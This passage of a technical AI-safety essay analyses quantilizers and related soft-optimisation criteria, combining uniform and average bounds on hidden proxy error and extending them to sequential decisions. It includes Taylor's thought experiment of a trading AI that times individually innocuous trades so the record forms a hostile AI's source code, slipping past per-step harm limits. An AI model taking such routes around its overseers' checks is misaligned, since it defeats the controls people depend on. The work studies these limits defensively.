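The worst case requires a real conflict between the objectives. Suppose instead that the agent has 100 options and each of the three objectives rates each option 0 or 1 by an independent coin toss. The chance that no option gets 1 from all three is about 1.6 in a million, so the agent almost certainly finds one and takes it. But if the true objective is a fourth one that the agent has never considered, that option scores only 0.5 on it on average, no better than an option picked at random. Weak hedging therefore seems a less general problem than the lack of realizability. Demski argues that conflicts are nevertheless likely in unfamiliar situations, because the hypotheses disagree most there and a search for higher scores tends to lead there.

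In the comments, John Maxwell argued that an uncertain agent would ask before doing anything drastic. In the table, learning which objective is true would raise the expected value from 0.6 to 1, so the agent should ask if asking lowers the expected value by less than 0.4. Demski agrees that the agent would investigate, but expects it to run out of useful questions while it still can't tell some hypotheses apart, at which point it would choose the first option. He also mentions a rule that raises each value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Under this rule the first two options score 0 and the agent would choose the compromise, though Demski expects the rule to have other problems.

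### Steep losses and constructed objectives

Armstrong replies that the one-half argument holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. People's values are usually fragile, so losing one important thing may be far worse than missing some extra benefit. If the first option scored −10 under the true objective, its expected value would be −3.4. The compromise would have the higher expected value for any score below −0.125.

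Suppose each objective needs a different resource and the agent divides a fixed budget between them. If value is proportional to the amount, the objective with the largest weight gets the whole budget. If value is the logarithm of the amount, the best split is proportional to the weights, so even an objective with a weight of 0.01 gets 1 percent of the budget.

This reply is persuasive about hedging, but it assumes that the designers know the shape of the true objective. Steep losses in a wrong objective have the same effect. If the first wrong objective rated an option at −10 and the other two objectives rated it at 1, its expected value would be −2.3 and the agent would reject it. Wei Dai worried that an agent that kept satisfying mistaken objectives could waste resources on an astronomical scale. Armstrong accepts some loss if maximising a single wrong objective would probably be worse.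 Demski would rather avoid assumptions about resources. He suggests that plausible hypotheses must largely agree because they all fit the same data, but doubts that this is enough.

Armstrong responds to the realizability problem by defining the desired objective as the output of a procedure that applies stated "normative assumptions" to observations of people. If the set of hypotheses is large enough, it then contains this objective by definition. This removes the technical problem, but the designers must still ask whether they would endorse what the procedure produces, and the agent could not detect a mistake in the normative assumptions. Demski's main reservation is that people do not exactly have a utility function, so he expects a method that does not assume realizability to be more robust.

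### Why an adversary calls for randomisation

Suppose ten actions each have a proxy score of 1, and one of them has a hidden cost of 1. An agent that considers each action equally likely to be the bad one assigns them all an expected value of 0.9, so it gains nothing by randomising. But if an opponent who knows the agent's policy decides where to put the cost, an agent that always takes the same action gets 0, while one that picks uniformly at random still gets 0.9 on average.

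Demski therefore argues that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires mixed strategies, of which the quantilizer is one. He accepts that a Bayesian can model an opponent. But an agent that correctly models the opponent's final choice still has no reason to randomise. In the running example, the maximiser did as well as the quantilizer against the adversary's equilibrium cost function. So randomising protects an agent only if its belief about the cost is wrong.

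### Soft optimisation from a generalisation bound

An intermediate proposal from 2023 keeps the learned distribution over objectives but does not trust it completely. It assumes that V lies between 0 and 1. Let φ(v|a) be the probability density that the distribution gives to a true value of v for action a. The designers assume a limit on its average error under D:

E_D[−ln φ(V(a)|a)] ≤ B

A low B means that the distribution usually assigns a high density to the real value of an ordinary action. Designers often train models of this kind on the same measure of error, so they can estimate that error from labelled examples kept out of training. A bound on the error for unseen examples is called a generalisation bound.

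The next step carries the bound over to the agent's strategy S, whose density ratio is at most 1/q. The quantilizer's proof needs a cost that is never negative, but −ln φ is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. Let M(a) be the logarithm of the highest density that φ gives to any value for action a. Then M(a) − ln φ(V(a)|a) is never negative, and

E_S[M(a) − ln φ(V(a)|a)] ≤ (B + E_D[M(a)])/q

The original derivation adds the lowest value of −ln φ instead of subtracting it. With the sign corrected, as here, the step is valid if the right-hand side is finite. The agent then picks the strategy with the highest worst-case expected value over all V that satisfy this inequality.

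The result is often a quantilizer. Suppose φ gives each action a normal distribution with mean m(a) and standard deviation σ(a), ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. For a given q, the best strategy is to rank actions by m(a) − λσ(a)² and draw from the top fraction q of D, where λ depends on q and the error bound. If σ is the same for every action, this is an ordinary quantilizer with m as its proxy. If the highest estimates are very uncertain, the agent skips them. With λ = 0.5, an action with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 scores 0.82, below one with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.895.

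The derivation slightly weakens the guarantee by replacing the original bound with one that depends only on the largest density ratio. In the running example, let φ be normal around U with the same spread for every action, so that B limits the mean-square error. If the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05, the proposal gives a quantilizer with q of about 0.14 and a guarantee of 0.796. The chi-squared strategy, which uses the original bound directly, guarantees 0.804.

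The proposal's main advantage is that V need not be one of the hypotheses. The distribution only has to assign reasonable density to the true values of actions drawn from D. The strategy departs further from D as the error bound tightens. Confining V to the range from 0 to 1 is a weakness for preventing disasters, because the worst catastrophe can then be only 1 point worse than the best outcome.

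*AISC team report* (Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up to these ideas at AI Safety Camp, a programme for short research projects. The team began with variations on the quantilizer but spent most of their time on its foundations and on toy examples. In one example, the proxy's error was normally distributed with a random standard deviation, which made large errors fairly common. As the proxy score rose, the expected true value first increased and then fell towards the prior average, so an agent with correct beliefs would not choose the options with the highest proxy scores.

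In another, the errors clustered around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 probably means a true value near 0.4, whereas a score of 0.6 probably means an error near 1 and a true value near −0.4. An agent using the correct distribution would therefore prefer the score of 0.4, which a rule that always prefers higher scores, such as a quantilizer, cannot do.

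Fischer and colleagues then gave the agent an estimated distribution instead of the correct one, and the Goodhart effect returned. They describe this as Goodhart's law one level up, since the estimated expected value is now the proxy. They doubt that adding a distribution over distributions would help, because the first distribution should already contain everything the agent knows. They left experiments on soft optimisation for future work, so their report does not show whether the generalisation bound works in practice.

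### A distribution good enough to maximise

The earlier theorems apply to W as they do to any other proxy. Maximising it is justified if it is close to V for every action, but if designers can limit only its average error under D, they have reason to quantilize. (Economists have criteria for acting on a model known to be wrong, and some learning agents use a set of distributions instead of one.)

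Armstrong thinks an agent could come close enough to a correct distribution by learning from the ways people misjudge their own uncertainty, although he told Demski it was unclear whether this would solve the problem completely. Demski doubts it, because the agent is a small part of the world and any distribution it can use explicitly will be much simpler than that world. He thinks the case for maximising expected value is unclear, but does not claim that doing so is wrong. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he praises quantilizers for giving a meaningful guarantee while assuming very little about what a catastrophe is. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether designers can obtain a distribution that stays accurate for the actions a strong optimiser would choose, and less about how to act on a correct one.

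## Imposing both bounds at once

Designers may know both a uniform bound and an average bound on the harm an agent can do. Suppose an agent answers emails for a shop, and the only harm it can do is to grant refunds it shouldn't. The payment system limits any refund to £200, which gives a uniform bound. An audit of past replies by staff finds that mistaken refunds cost an average of £2 per email, which gives an average bound. The maximiser's guarantee uses only the £200 figure, and the quantilizer's uses only the £2 figure.

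A criterion that uses both bounds should reduce to the known results when either bound is uninformative. Designers should be able to compute it from proxy scores and a sample of trusted behaviour, and its inputs should be quantities they have some hope of knowing.

### Carey's cases

Carey assumes the average bound throughout and varies the other limits on the hidden term.

If the hidden term has an upper limit b but no lower limit, the best strategy is a quantilizer, with the guarantee

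E_S[U] − k/q − b(1/q − 1)

With b = 0 this is Taylor's result. At q = 1 the last term vanishes, so the imitator's guarantee doesn't depend on b.

If the hidden term has a lower limit −c but no upper limit, the best strategy is either the maximiser, with a guarantee of max U − c, or the imitator, with a guarantee of E_D[U] − k. Quantilizing with q below 1 doesn't improve on the better of these two because the quantilizer never takes the lowest-ranked actions. The adversary can satisfy the average bound by giving those actions very large hidden benefits, then set the hidden term to −c for everything the quantilizer does. In the running example with c = 0.3 and k = 0.02, the maximiser is guaranteed 0.70, the 0.2-quantilizer 0.60 and the imitator 0.48.

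If the hidden term has neither limit, only the imitator has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than D does and another less often. The adversary can lower the value of the first action and raise the value of the second while keeping the average under D the same. Scaling up both changes makes the agent's loss arbitrarily large.

Carey slightly misstates the theorem for the case with only a lower limit. In Carey's wording, no strategy's guarantee can exceed either E_D[U] − k or max U − c, but the maximiser's guarantee of 0.70 exceeds the imitator's 0.48. The proof shows that every guarantee is at most a weighted average of the two values, so no guarantee can exceed the larger one, and Carey's recommendation is still right.

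These results leave out the case where the hidden term has limits on both sides, which is the shop's situation.

### The worst expected cost

The following derivation is not from a published source. Carey does not treat the two limits together, and a limited search found no proof of the combined case.

Suppose first that b = 0, so the hidden cost C lies between 0 and c for every action and averages at most k under D. For any strategy S and any number t ≥ 0,

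E_S[C] = t·E_D[C] + Σ (S(a) − tD(a))C(a) ≤ tk + c·Σ max(S(a) − tD(a), 0)

The first term is at most tk by the average bound. In the sum, C(a) is at most c where the bracket is positive and at least zero where it is negative. The inequality holds for every t, so the smallest value of the right-hand side over t also bounds the cost.

The adversary can reach that smallest value. It ranks the actions by density ratio and assigns a cost of c to each in turn, starting with the highest ratio, until the average under D reaches k. The last action may receive only part of c. If t is the density ratio at which the allowance runs out, every action with a higher ratio costs c and every action with a lower ratio costs nothing, so both steps of the inequality become equalities. (If some allowance remains when every action the agent takes already costs c, then t = 0 and the expected cost is c.) Therefore

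worst expected cost of S = min over t ≥ 0 of [tk + c·Σ max(S(a) − tD(a), 0)]

This is an instance of linear-programming duality, in which a maximisation under linear constraints has the same value as a minimisation over multipliers for those constraints. Here t is the multiplier for the average bound, so raising k slightly would raise the worst expected cost by t times the increase in k.

When k is less than c, the formula gives k for the imitator, the smaller of c and k/q for a quantilizer without ties, and c for a maximiser whose chosen action has almost zero probability under D.

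The adversary's problem also arises in statistics, where a statistician must judge from a single action whether it came from S or from D, and may wrongly attribute D's actions to S at most a fraction k/c of the time. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test attributes to S the actions with the highest density ratios. The worst expected cost is c times the probability that this test correctly identifies an action from S. With c = 0.5 and k = 0.02, the permitted error rate is 4 percent. If S is the 0.2-quantilizer, the best test identifies its actions 20 percent of the time, so the worst expected cost is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

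When t is at least 1, the sum in the formula is a hockey-stick divergence. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) finds that this family of divergences gives the tightest bounds on what such tests can achieve. A single divergence, such as KL, generally gives a looser bound.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves a closely related result. If the proxy's error lies in an interval of width M, moving from a base policy to another policy changes the expected error by at most M√(KL/2). The bound applies to training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt, provided the designers limit the divergence in behaviour and not just the number of edits to the prompt.

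Adding the average bound k limits the expected cost to at most k + c√(KL/2). This limit comes from setting t = 1 in the formula above and then applying Pinsker's inequality, which loosens the limit further. For the 0.2-quantilizer with c = 0.5 and k = 0.02, the limit is 0.47. Setting t = 1 without Pinsker's inequality gives 0.42, and the best value, t = 5, gives 0.10. The paper calls its inequality elementary and notes that it can be loose.

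*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also assumes two bounds, but they play different roles. One limits the size of the rewards, and the other limits an average of the squared error under the base policy, with a parameter that can give more weight to large errors.

### Why mixing the policies never helps

One might expect the best strategy to be a compromise, such as maximising half the time and quantilizing the other half. It isn't. The best guarantee under both bounds is the larger of two numbers:

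- the maximiser's guarantee, max U − c
- the best quantilizer's guarantee, the highest value of E[U] − k/q over all q

To prove this, let S be any strategy and t the value that gives its worst expected cost. We split each action's probability into the part up to tD(a) and any excess above it. If the lower parts sum to m, the excess sums to 1 − m.

The excess incurs the full cost c and has a proxy score of at most max U, so it contributes at most (1 − m)(max U − c) to the guarantee.

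The lower parts, divided by m, form a strategy whose density ratio is at most t/m. Their contribution to the guarantee is m times that strategy's expected proxy score, minus tk. With q = m/t, the bound on the density ratio is 1/q and the contribution equals m times (expected proxy score − k/q). Since the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any strategy with a density ratio of at most 1/q, the contribution is at most m times the q-quantilizer's guarantee.

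The guarantee of S is therefore at most a weighted average of a quantilizer's guarantee and the maximiser's, with weights m and 1 − m, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. (If m = 0, the guarantee of S is at most max U − c.) Both the quantilizer's guarantee and the maximiser's are attainable, because the bounds that gave them still hold when the designers add another bound.

The best quantilizer's guarantee is also easy to compute. It is the number v for which

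E_D[max(U(a) − v, 0)] = k

If q is the probability under D of a score above v, the left-hand side equals q(E[U] − v), where E[U] is the q-quantilizer's expected proxy score. Solving for v gives v = E[U] − k/q. If v is below every score, the formula gives the imitator's guarantee.

The left-hand side falls as v rises, so we can test the maximiser's guarantee by putting max U − c in place of v. Quantilizing is better exactly when

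E_D[max(c − (max U − U(a)), 0)] > k

The inner bracket is how far an action's score falls short of the maximum. Quantilizing is therefore attractive only when actions drawn from the trusted distribution D often score within c of that maximum.

Suppose five equally likely demonstrations score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the highest score an optimiser can find is 1, and k = 0.06. Two demonstrations exceed v = 0.65, by 0.05 and 0.25, so the excess averaged over all five is 0.06, equal to k. The best quantilizer therefore draws from the top two demonstrations and guarantees 0.65. The designers should maximise if c is below 0.35. The calculation requires only the sample's scores, the maximum and the two bounds.

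### When to switch

In the running example, the test becomes c²/2 > k for c up to 1, so with k = 0.02, quantilizing is better when c is above 0.2. The table gives the guarantees of five strategies for different values of c. The mixture maximises half the time and otherwise acts as the 0.2-quantilizer. The KL strategy has β = 0.05, as before.

| Strategy | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
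| Imitator | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equal mixture | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | None |
| KL | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Maximiser | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | None |

The mixture's guarantee is always the average of the guarantees of its two parts. The best guarantee changes smoothly with c, but the best policy switches abruptly at c = 0.2 from taking a single action to drawing evenly from the top fifth.

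Underestimating c does much more harm than overestimating it. If designers quantilize when they should have maximised, their guarantee in this example is at most 0.1 lower than it could have been. If they maximise because they believe c is 0.19 and it is really 10, their guarantee is −9. A designer who is unsure which side of the switch c falls on should therefore usually quantilize, provided k is reliable.

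The uniform bound is most useful for tasks where trusted behaviour hardly ever succeeds. In the earlier research problem, people find an apparent solution, worth 1, once in 10,000 attempts. If k = 0.0005, the best quantilizer is the imitator, which guarantees only −0.0004. A maximiser with c = 0.3 guarantees 0.70. But this requires an argument that even the strangest apparent solution could not be overvalued by more than 0.3, and the average bound does not help establish this.

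### Adding hidden upside

Now suppose the hidden term can be positive, up to a limit of b. Define a new cost C′(a) = b − I(a). It lies between 0 and c + b for every action, and its average under D is at most k + b. Since V = U + b − C′, the earlier result applies with c + b in place of c and k + b in place of k, after which we add b back to the guarantee. The best guarantee is therefore the larger of

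max U − c

and the highest value over q of

E[U] − k/q − b(1/q − 1)

The maximiser's guarantee does not change, because the two b's cancel, and neither does the imitator's. Only quantilizers with q below 1 lose anything.

In the running example, the best q is √(2(k + b)), capped at 1. With k = 0.02, this gives the following values.

| b | Best q | Guarantee | Maximise if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
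| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.48 or more | 1 (imitator) | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Even an upside of 0.1, a tenth of the range of proxy scores, removes more than half of quantilizing's advantage over imitation. Once b reaches 0.48, the designers should never quantilize with q below 1. In general, this holds when k + b is at least the difference between the average and the lowest proxy score under D.

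All of Carey's cases follow from the combined formula.

| What the designers can assume besides the average bound | Limit taken | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on the hidden term | c → ∞ | Quantilizer, including the imitator at q = 1 |
| A lower limit | b → ∞ | Maximiser or imitator, whichever has the higher guarantee |
| Neither | c and b → ∞ | Imitator |

The formula also covers the case where k is at least c. The average bound then adds nothing, and the best policy is to maximise.

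### Butterfly effects

The upside bound helps to explain a worry Taylor raised about quantilizers. Ordinary actions may have enormous indirect consequences, some very good and some very bad. Ordinary behaviour would then have a large expected harm, offset by an equally large expected benefit. A quantilizer might lose that benefit while keeping most of the harm.

The earlier case with hidden terms of +1,000 and −1,000 has k = 0 and b = 1,000. The formula therefore gives the 0.5-quantilizer a guarantee of −999.25, which is exactly what that agent received. Milder selection is also dangerous. A 0.99-quantilizer excludes only the lowest-ranked 1% of actions, but the adversary can put benefits of 1,000 on those actions and spread the corresponding harm over the rest. This gives a guarantee of about −9.6, compared with 0.5 for the imitator.

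An agent that imitates only part of the time has the same problem. If it imitates half the time and quantilizes the other half, it keeps at least half of every hidden benefit, but the proof above still applies, so its guarantee is no better than the larger of the imitator's and the best quantilizer's.

This worst case arises only if the proxy ranking separates actions with good indirect consequences from actions with bad ones. If the indirect consequences are independent of the proxy score, a quantilizer keeps benefits and harms in their original proportions, so the expected hidden term is the same as under D. The danger can arise when the proxy penalises something that produces rare benefits. For example, a proxy that scores nurses on speed would rank double-checking a dose near the bottom, although the check occasionally saves a life. A quantilizer would drop the double-check along with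 other slow actions and lose that benefit.

A large b can also exaggerate the possible loss when hidden benefits are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand has a hidden benefit of 100, and the other actions have hidden costs that bring the average hidden term to zero. With b = 100, the formula allows a 0.9-quantilizer to lose up to 11.1. But the average overstatement under D, which is the quantity Kosoy uses, is only 0.1, so the expected loss is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Designers who can measure the average overstatement separately can quantilize without b, but they still need the ordinary average of the hidden term to see that imitation is safe. In the case with hidden terms of ±1,000, using the average overstatement of 500 would guarantee the imitator only −499.5, although its real expected value is 0.5.

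The forum post *When to use quantilization* argues that an AI's actions can bring astronomical benefits or harms, so no limit on the hidden term is realistic in either direction for a fully general, autonomous task. In that case, only imitation is theoretically safe. The post mentions brain emulation and factored cognition, which breaks reasoning into small steps, as ways to build on imitation, but predicts that the resulting systems would think faster than people, not better.

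The post lists four conditions under which quantilizing might work for narrower tasks. A small improvement on human performance must be enough. The proxy and the demonstrations must together contain everything important. The AI must not reduce the frequency of very large unseen benefits, and the proxy score must rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. The post leaves open whether any realistic and important task meets all four conditions.

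The third condition is easy to overlook because it concerns actions the agent has stopped taking, so an audit of the harm a quantilizer does would not reveal it.

### Does unification prove anything?

The fact that one formula contains several known policies is weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because almost every way of restraining an optimiser is optimal against some set of errors. A designer could therefore choose a policy first and then construct a set of errors to justify it.

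Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning. For a single decision, it says that any suitably continuous convex penalty Ω(S) satisfies

E_S[U] − Ω(S) = min over C of [E_S[U − C] + Ω*(C)]

where Ω*(C) = max over S of (E_S[C] − Ω(S)). Here C may be positive or negative. The penalised score is therefore the result of a game in which an adversary changes the objective and pays a price of Ω*(C) for the change. Husain and colleagues also show that the policy with the highest penalised score is optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward. The worst expected cost derived above is itself a convex function of S, so the combined criterion is one of these games.

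The theorem leaves open whether a particular game describes a danger that designers care about. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out the set of changes that each of several penalties protects against. For a KL penalty with coefficient β, written with the hidden term, the set is

E_D[e^(−I/β)] ≤ 1

For every hidden term in the set, E_S[V] is at least E_S[U] − β·KL(S‖D).

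This set is an odd description of a flawed proxy. Because the exponential function is convex, the condition implies that E_D[I] is at least zero, so the proxy cannot overstate the true value of trusted behaviour on average. The set therefore excludes any hidden cost that is never negative and is positive on at least one action that D takes. (The earlier KL bound allows such costs, which is why it has the extra ln M term.) Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the adversary has to balance reductions in the reward of some actions with increases for others.

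In the running example with β = 0.05, the best strategy's penalised score is 0.85. In the corresponding worst case, every action has a true value of 0.85, because the adversary has lowered the top action by 0.15 and raised the bottom one by 0.85. Few designers worry about this case, in which an imitator would do far better than its proxy score.

Brekelmans and colleagues give a similar example in a grid world, where the agent gains 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises it for moving towards the water.

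They also show that two penalties can lead to the same policy but protect against different sets. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, leads to the same policy as a KL penalty measured from a uniform distribution, but the two penalised scores differ by a constant, so their guarantees differ. Knowing that a policy is optimal for some set therefore doesn't tell us which set it is.

The objection is correct about formal unification, but criteria can still differ in whether someone could have reason to believe their assumptions before knowing which policy those assumptions favour. The bounds c, k and b do better on this test than a bound on an exponential moment, because each has a plain meaning outside the theorem. For example, the payment system sets the limit on refunds, and the average cost of mistaken refunds is a fact about past emails. Estimating the bounds reliably is a separate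 problem, and b may be the hardest to estimate, since it concerns benefits that nobody has listed.

The set is also crude, because it lets the adversary place a cost wherever the agent's density ratio is highest, however implausible that is, and ignores anything designers know about particular kinds of action. Suppose half of D's actions are emails with an average hidden cost of 0.001 and half are payments with an average of 0.04, so the overall average is 0.0205. An agent that draws only from the top fifth of the emails has a density ratio of 10, so the overall average limits its expected cost only to 0.205, while the separate average for emails limits it to 0.005.

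Further averages like these add more prices to the minimisation but do not make it harder in principle. With a separate price for each kind of action, the worst expected cost is still a linear program. The simple choice between maximising and quantilizing does not survive, however, because the best strategy may select hard among emails and imitate for payments. The theorem about mixing depends on having only one average bound, and replacing that bound with a mean-square one also breaks it, as the chi-squared strategy showed. (The intermediate strategies in the Hölder family arise in the same way.)

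### Economists' criteria

Economists have studied decisions under unreliable probabilities for decades. One motivation is the Ellsberg paradox. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes it with two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mixture. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black within either urn, but they prefer to bet on red from the urn with known proportions. No single probability for red in the unknown urn explains both choices.

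Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give a very general criterion for such choices. A person evaluates an option f by

min over p of [E_p[u(f)] + ψ(p)]

where p is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, u measures value, and ψ(p) is a penalty for distributions the person finds implausible. To apply this here, let each state be a possible hidden term. An agent's strategy is then an option whose value in that state is E_S[U + I].

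Two choices of ψ reproduce the positions discussed so far. If ψ is zero for one distribution and infinite for all others, the agent is the Bayesian who maximises expected V. If ψ is zero for every distribution over a set of allowed hidden terms and infinite otherwise, the agent maximises the guarantee, as in the combined theorem. Economists call the second criterion maxmin expected utility, following Gilboa and Schmeidler.

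Multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent introduced, fall in between. The agent has a best guess p₀, and ψ(p) = θ·KL(p‖p₀), where a smaller θ means less trust in the guess. The value of an option then has the closed form

−θ ln E_p₀[e^(−V/θ)]

This can correct the weak hedging that Demski described. In the earlier table of three objectives, the option that served both wrong objectives had an expected value of 0.60 and the compromise had 0.55. With θ = 5, the multiplier values are 0.58 and 0.55, so the agent still chooses the first option. With θ = 1, they are 0.48 and 0.55, so it chooses the compromise.

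It does not correct a failure of realizability, because the adversary can only use hypotheses the agent already considers, whatever the value of θ. The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a hypothesis that has zero probability under p₀.

These criteria rest on different axioms. Strzalecki shows that, within the general class, only multiplier preferences satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same results in some event, those results should not affect which option the agent prefers. Maxmin preferences instead satisfy certainty independence, under which the ranking of two options should not change if the agent has some fixed probability of receiving the same constant result whichever it chooses.

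Multiplier preferences can violate certainty independence. The agent with θ = 1 preferred the compromise, but it switches to the option that serves both wrong objectives if its choice has only a one in ten chance of taking effect and it otherwise receives zero. That option is then worth 0.059 and the compromise 0.055. The agent's caution depends on the size of the stakes relative to θ. Designers who want the same choice however likely it is to take effect have a reason to prefer a fixed set of hidden terms, though the axiom doesn't determine which set.

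*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) combines both approaches in what it calls constrained multiplier preferences. The paper is about statistical estimation with an unreliable model, not the control of AI agents. Its criterion is restricted to distributions that satisfy hard constraints, and it penalises their KL divergence from the model. In the paper's example, two teams run an experiment, and the researcher trusts one team to have followed the protocol but suspects that the other may have deviated from it. The constraints preserve features of the trusted team's data. The rest can depart from the model, with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence.

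This resembles imposing both bounds, since each kind of knowledge restricts the adversary differently. When the constraints fix certain averages, Andrews and colleagues derive a dual with one multiplier for each average, and each multiplier plays the same role as t in the worst expected cost. They also find that concern about a wrong model need not change the decision. With squared-error loss and large samples, ordinary maximum likelihood remains optimal when there are no constraints or when the constraints fix only the mean of the sample averages, but it needs an adjustment when they also fix higher moments. Similarly, a maximiser in the running example has no reason to change its policy if c rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

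None of this determines which set of hidden terms is right. Andrews and colleagues note that the axioms for the general class leave the penalty unspecified, and that the choice of criterion substantively affects the resulting procedure. Even complete knowledge of an agent's preferences may not reveal its penalty. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) proves that only one penalty ψ fits a given set of preferences if utility is unbounded, but many can if utility is bounded. For example, when all values lie between 0 and 1, the adversary would never accept a penalty above 1 to change the distribution, so a penalty of 2 and an infinite penalty lead to the same choices.

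## Whether the guarantees survive a sequence of decisions

The quantilizer's guarantee covers a single choice. An agent could treat its entire course of action as one choice, but the number of possible courses grows exponentially with their length, so most agents have to choose step by step. A uniform bound still gives a guarantee in this case, because reward errors at successive steps simply add up. An average bound may fail, because an agent that is slightly more selective than people at every step can end up in situations that people almost never reach.

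### Quantilizing one step at a time

In one of Taylor's examples, an agent plays two independent games. In each game it names a number between 0 and 1, and its score is that number. D is uniform. With q = 0.125, the agent can quantilize in two ways.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. These pairs make up 1/64 of all pairs, so the density ratio for pairs is 64. If the agent quantilizes the pair instead, it draws from the best eighth of pairs by total score, those that add up to at least 1.5, and the density ratio is 8. Suppose that harm arises only when both numbers exceed 0.875. The expected cost is then 64 times that of D if the agent quantilizes each game separately, and 8 times if it quantilizes the pair.

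The first agent does score higher, with an average total of 1.875 against 1.667. But to keep its density ratio for pairs down to 8, it would need a q of about 0.35 in each game, and its average total would then be 1.646, slightly below the 1.667 from quantilizing the pair.

If the agent makes T separate choices, the density ratio for complete sequences can reach (1/q)^T, which is about a million for q = 0.5 and T = 20. If sequences drawn from D have an average hidden cost of 0.0001, the agent's expected cost could then be about 105.

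Designers could instead fix the ratio for the whole sequence and divide it among the choices. A total ratio of 10 over 20 choices allows q = 0.89 at each one, which raises the average score per choice from 0.50 to 0.55. Quantilizing whole sequences with q = 0.1 raises the average to about 0.61. With 1,000 choices, the two methods give averages of 0.501 and 0.516, so a fixed limit on the total ratio allows little improvement on a long task.

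The same issue arises with language models, because they write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Best-of-n sampling over complete responses has a density ratio of at most n, however long the responses are. A model that drew each of 500 tokens from the better half of its options could reach a ratio of 2^500.

### Costs that add up

The 1/q limit returns if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of a separate cost for each choice. In independent games, with C_t as the cost of choice t,

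E_S[C] = Σ E_S[C_t] ≤ (1/q) Σ E_D[C_t] = E_D[C]/q

The middle step uses only the distribution of each choice on its own, so the huge ratios for complete sequences no longer matter. In Taylor's two games, the agent that quantilizes each choice separately would have at most 8 times the expected cost of D.

Taylor warns that this assumption can be dangerous, and gives a thought experiment. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and D chooses between the two at random. Another computer adds a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. The AI could time its trades so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI.

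Each of those trades has a probability of one half under D, so its density ratio is at most 2. A designer who assumed that harm adds up across trades would conclude that the AI is at most twice as harmful as random trading. But the harm comes from the pattern of trades as a whole rather than from any single trade, and random trading would produce that exact file with a probability of only one in 2^1,000,000.

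Taylor does not think an agent that quantilized each trade separately would do this, presumably because it would choose each trade for that trade's own expected profit. The example is an objection to the assumption because the assumption would allow the harmful trader. Taylor asks for a weaker assumption that permits separate quantilizing but rules out that trader.

If costs depend on at most m consecutive choices, quantilizing each choice separately has an expected cost at most (1/q)^m times that of D. For q = 0.5 and m = 3, this factor is 8 instead of a million. However, the harmful trader satisfies the same limit, so this does not answer Taylor's question.

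### When early choices lead to later ones

Additive costs are not enough when one choice affects the situation the agent faces at the next. Suppose a corridor has 20 doors, and at each door people go on half the time and turn back half the time. Going through the last door costs 1, and every other action costs 0. People incur the cost about once in a million visits, while a 0.5-quantilizer whose proxy rewards progress goes on at every door and incurs it on every visit.

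The loss here comes from a single event, so it is additive in the ordinary sense. The proof fails because it compares the agent and D in the same situations, but the agent reaches the last door far more often than people do.

A stronger assumption restores the guarantee. If D's expected cost at the next step is at most k in every situation the agent can reach, then quantilizing separately at each of T steps has a total expected cost of at most Tk/q. The corridor violates this assumption because a person standing at the last door goes through it half the time. An audit of ordinary visits would not reveal the violation, since hardly anyone in the sample would have reached that door.

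### Quantilal policies

Kosoy addresses the problem by comparing how often two policies visit each state. The agent acts in a finite Markov decision process whose rules it knows, with a reward R(s) for each state. A reference policy replaces D. Let Z(s) be the share of time the agent's policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy.

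The hidden cost is η times an unknown penalty P(s), which is never negative and averages at most 1 over the states the reference policy visits. As in the one-step game, η has the role of k. Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it has the highest expected reward minus hidden cost when an adversary chooses the penalty. The adversary does best by putting the entire penalty on the state where Z(s)/Z₀(s) is largest, so a quantilal policy maximises

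Σ Z(s)R(s) − η·max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s)

This is the quantilizer's guarantee with visit frequencies in place of probabilities. If the agent could produce any visit frequencies, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. It usually can't, because the environment determines which states lead to which.

There is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. With the usual geometric discount, this policy can be stationary, depending only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomise.

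Kosoy finds the guaranteed value by solving the adversary's side of the game as a linear program. The agent's side is a linear program too. Let x(s,a) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The agent chooses x and a number z to maximise

Σ x(s,a)R(s) − ηz

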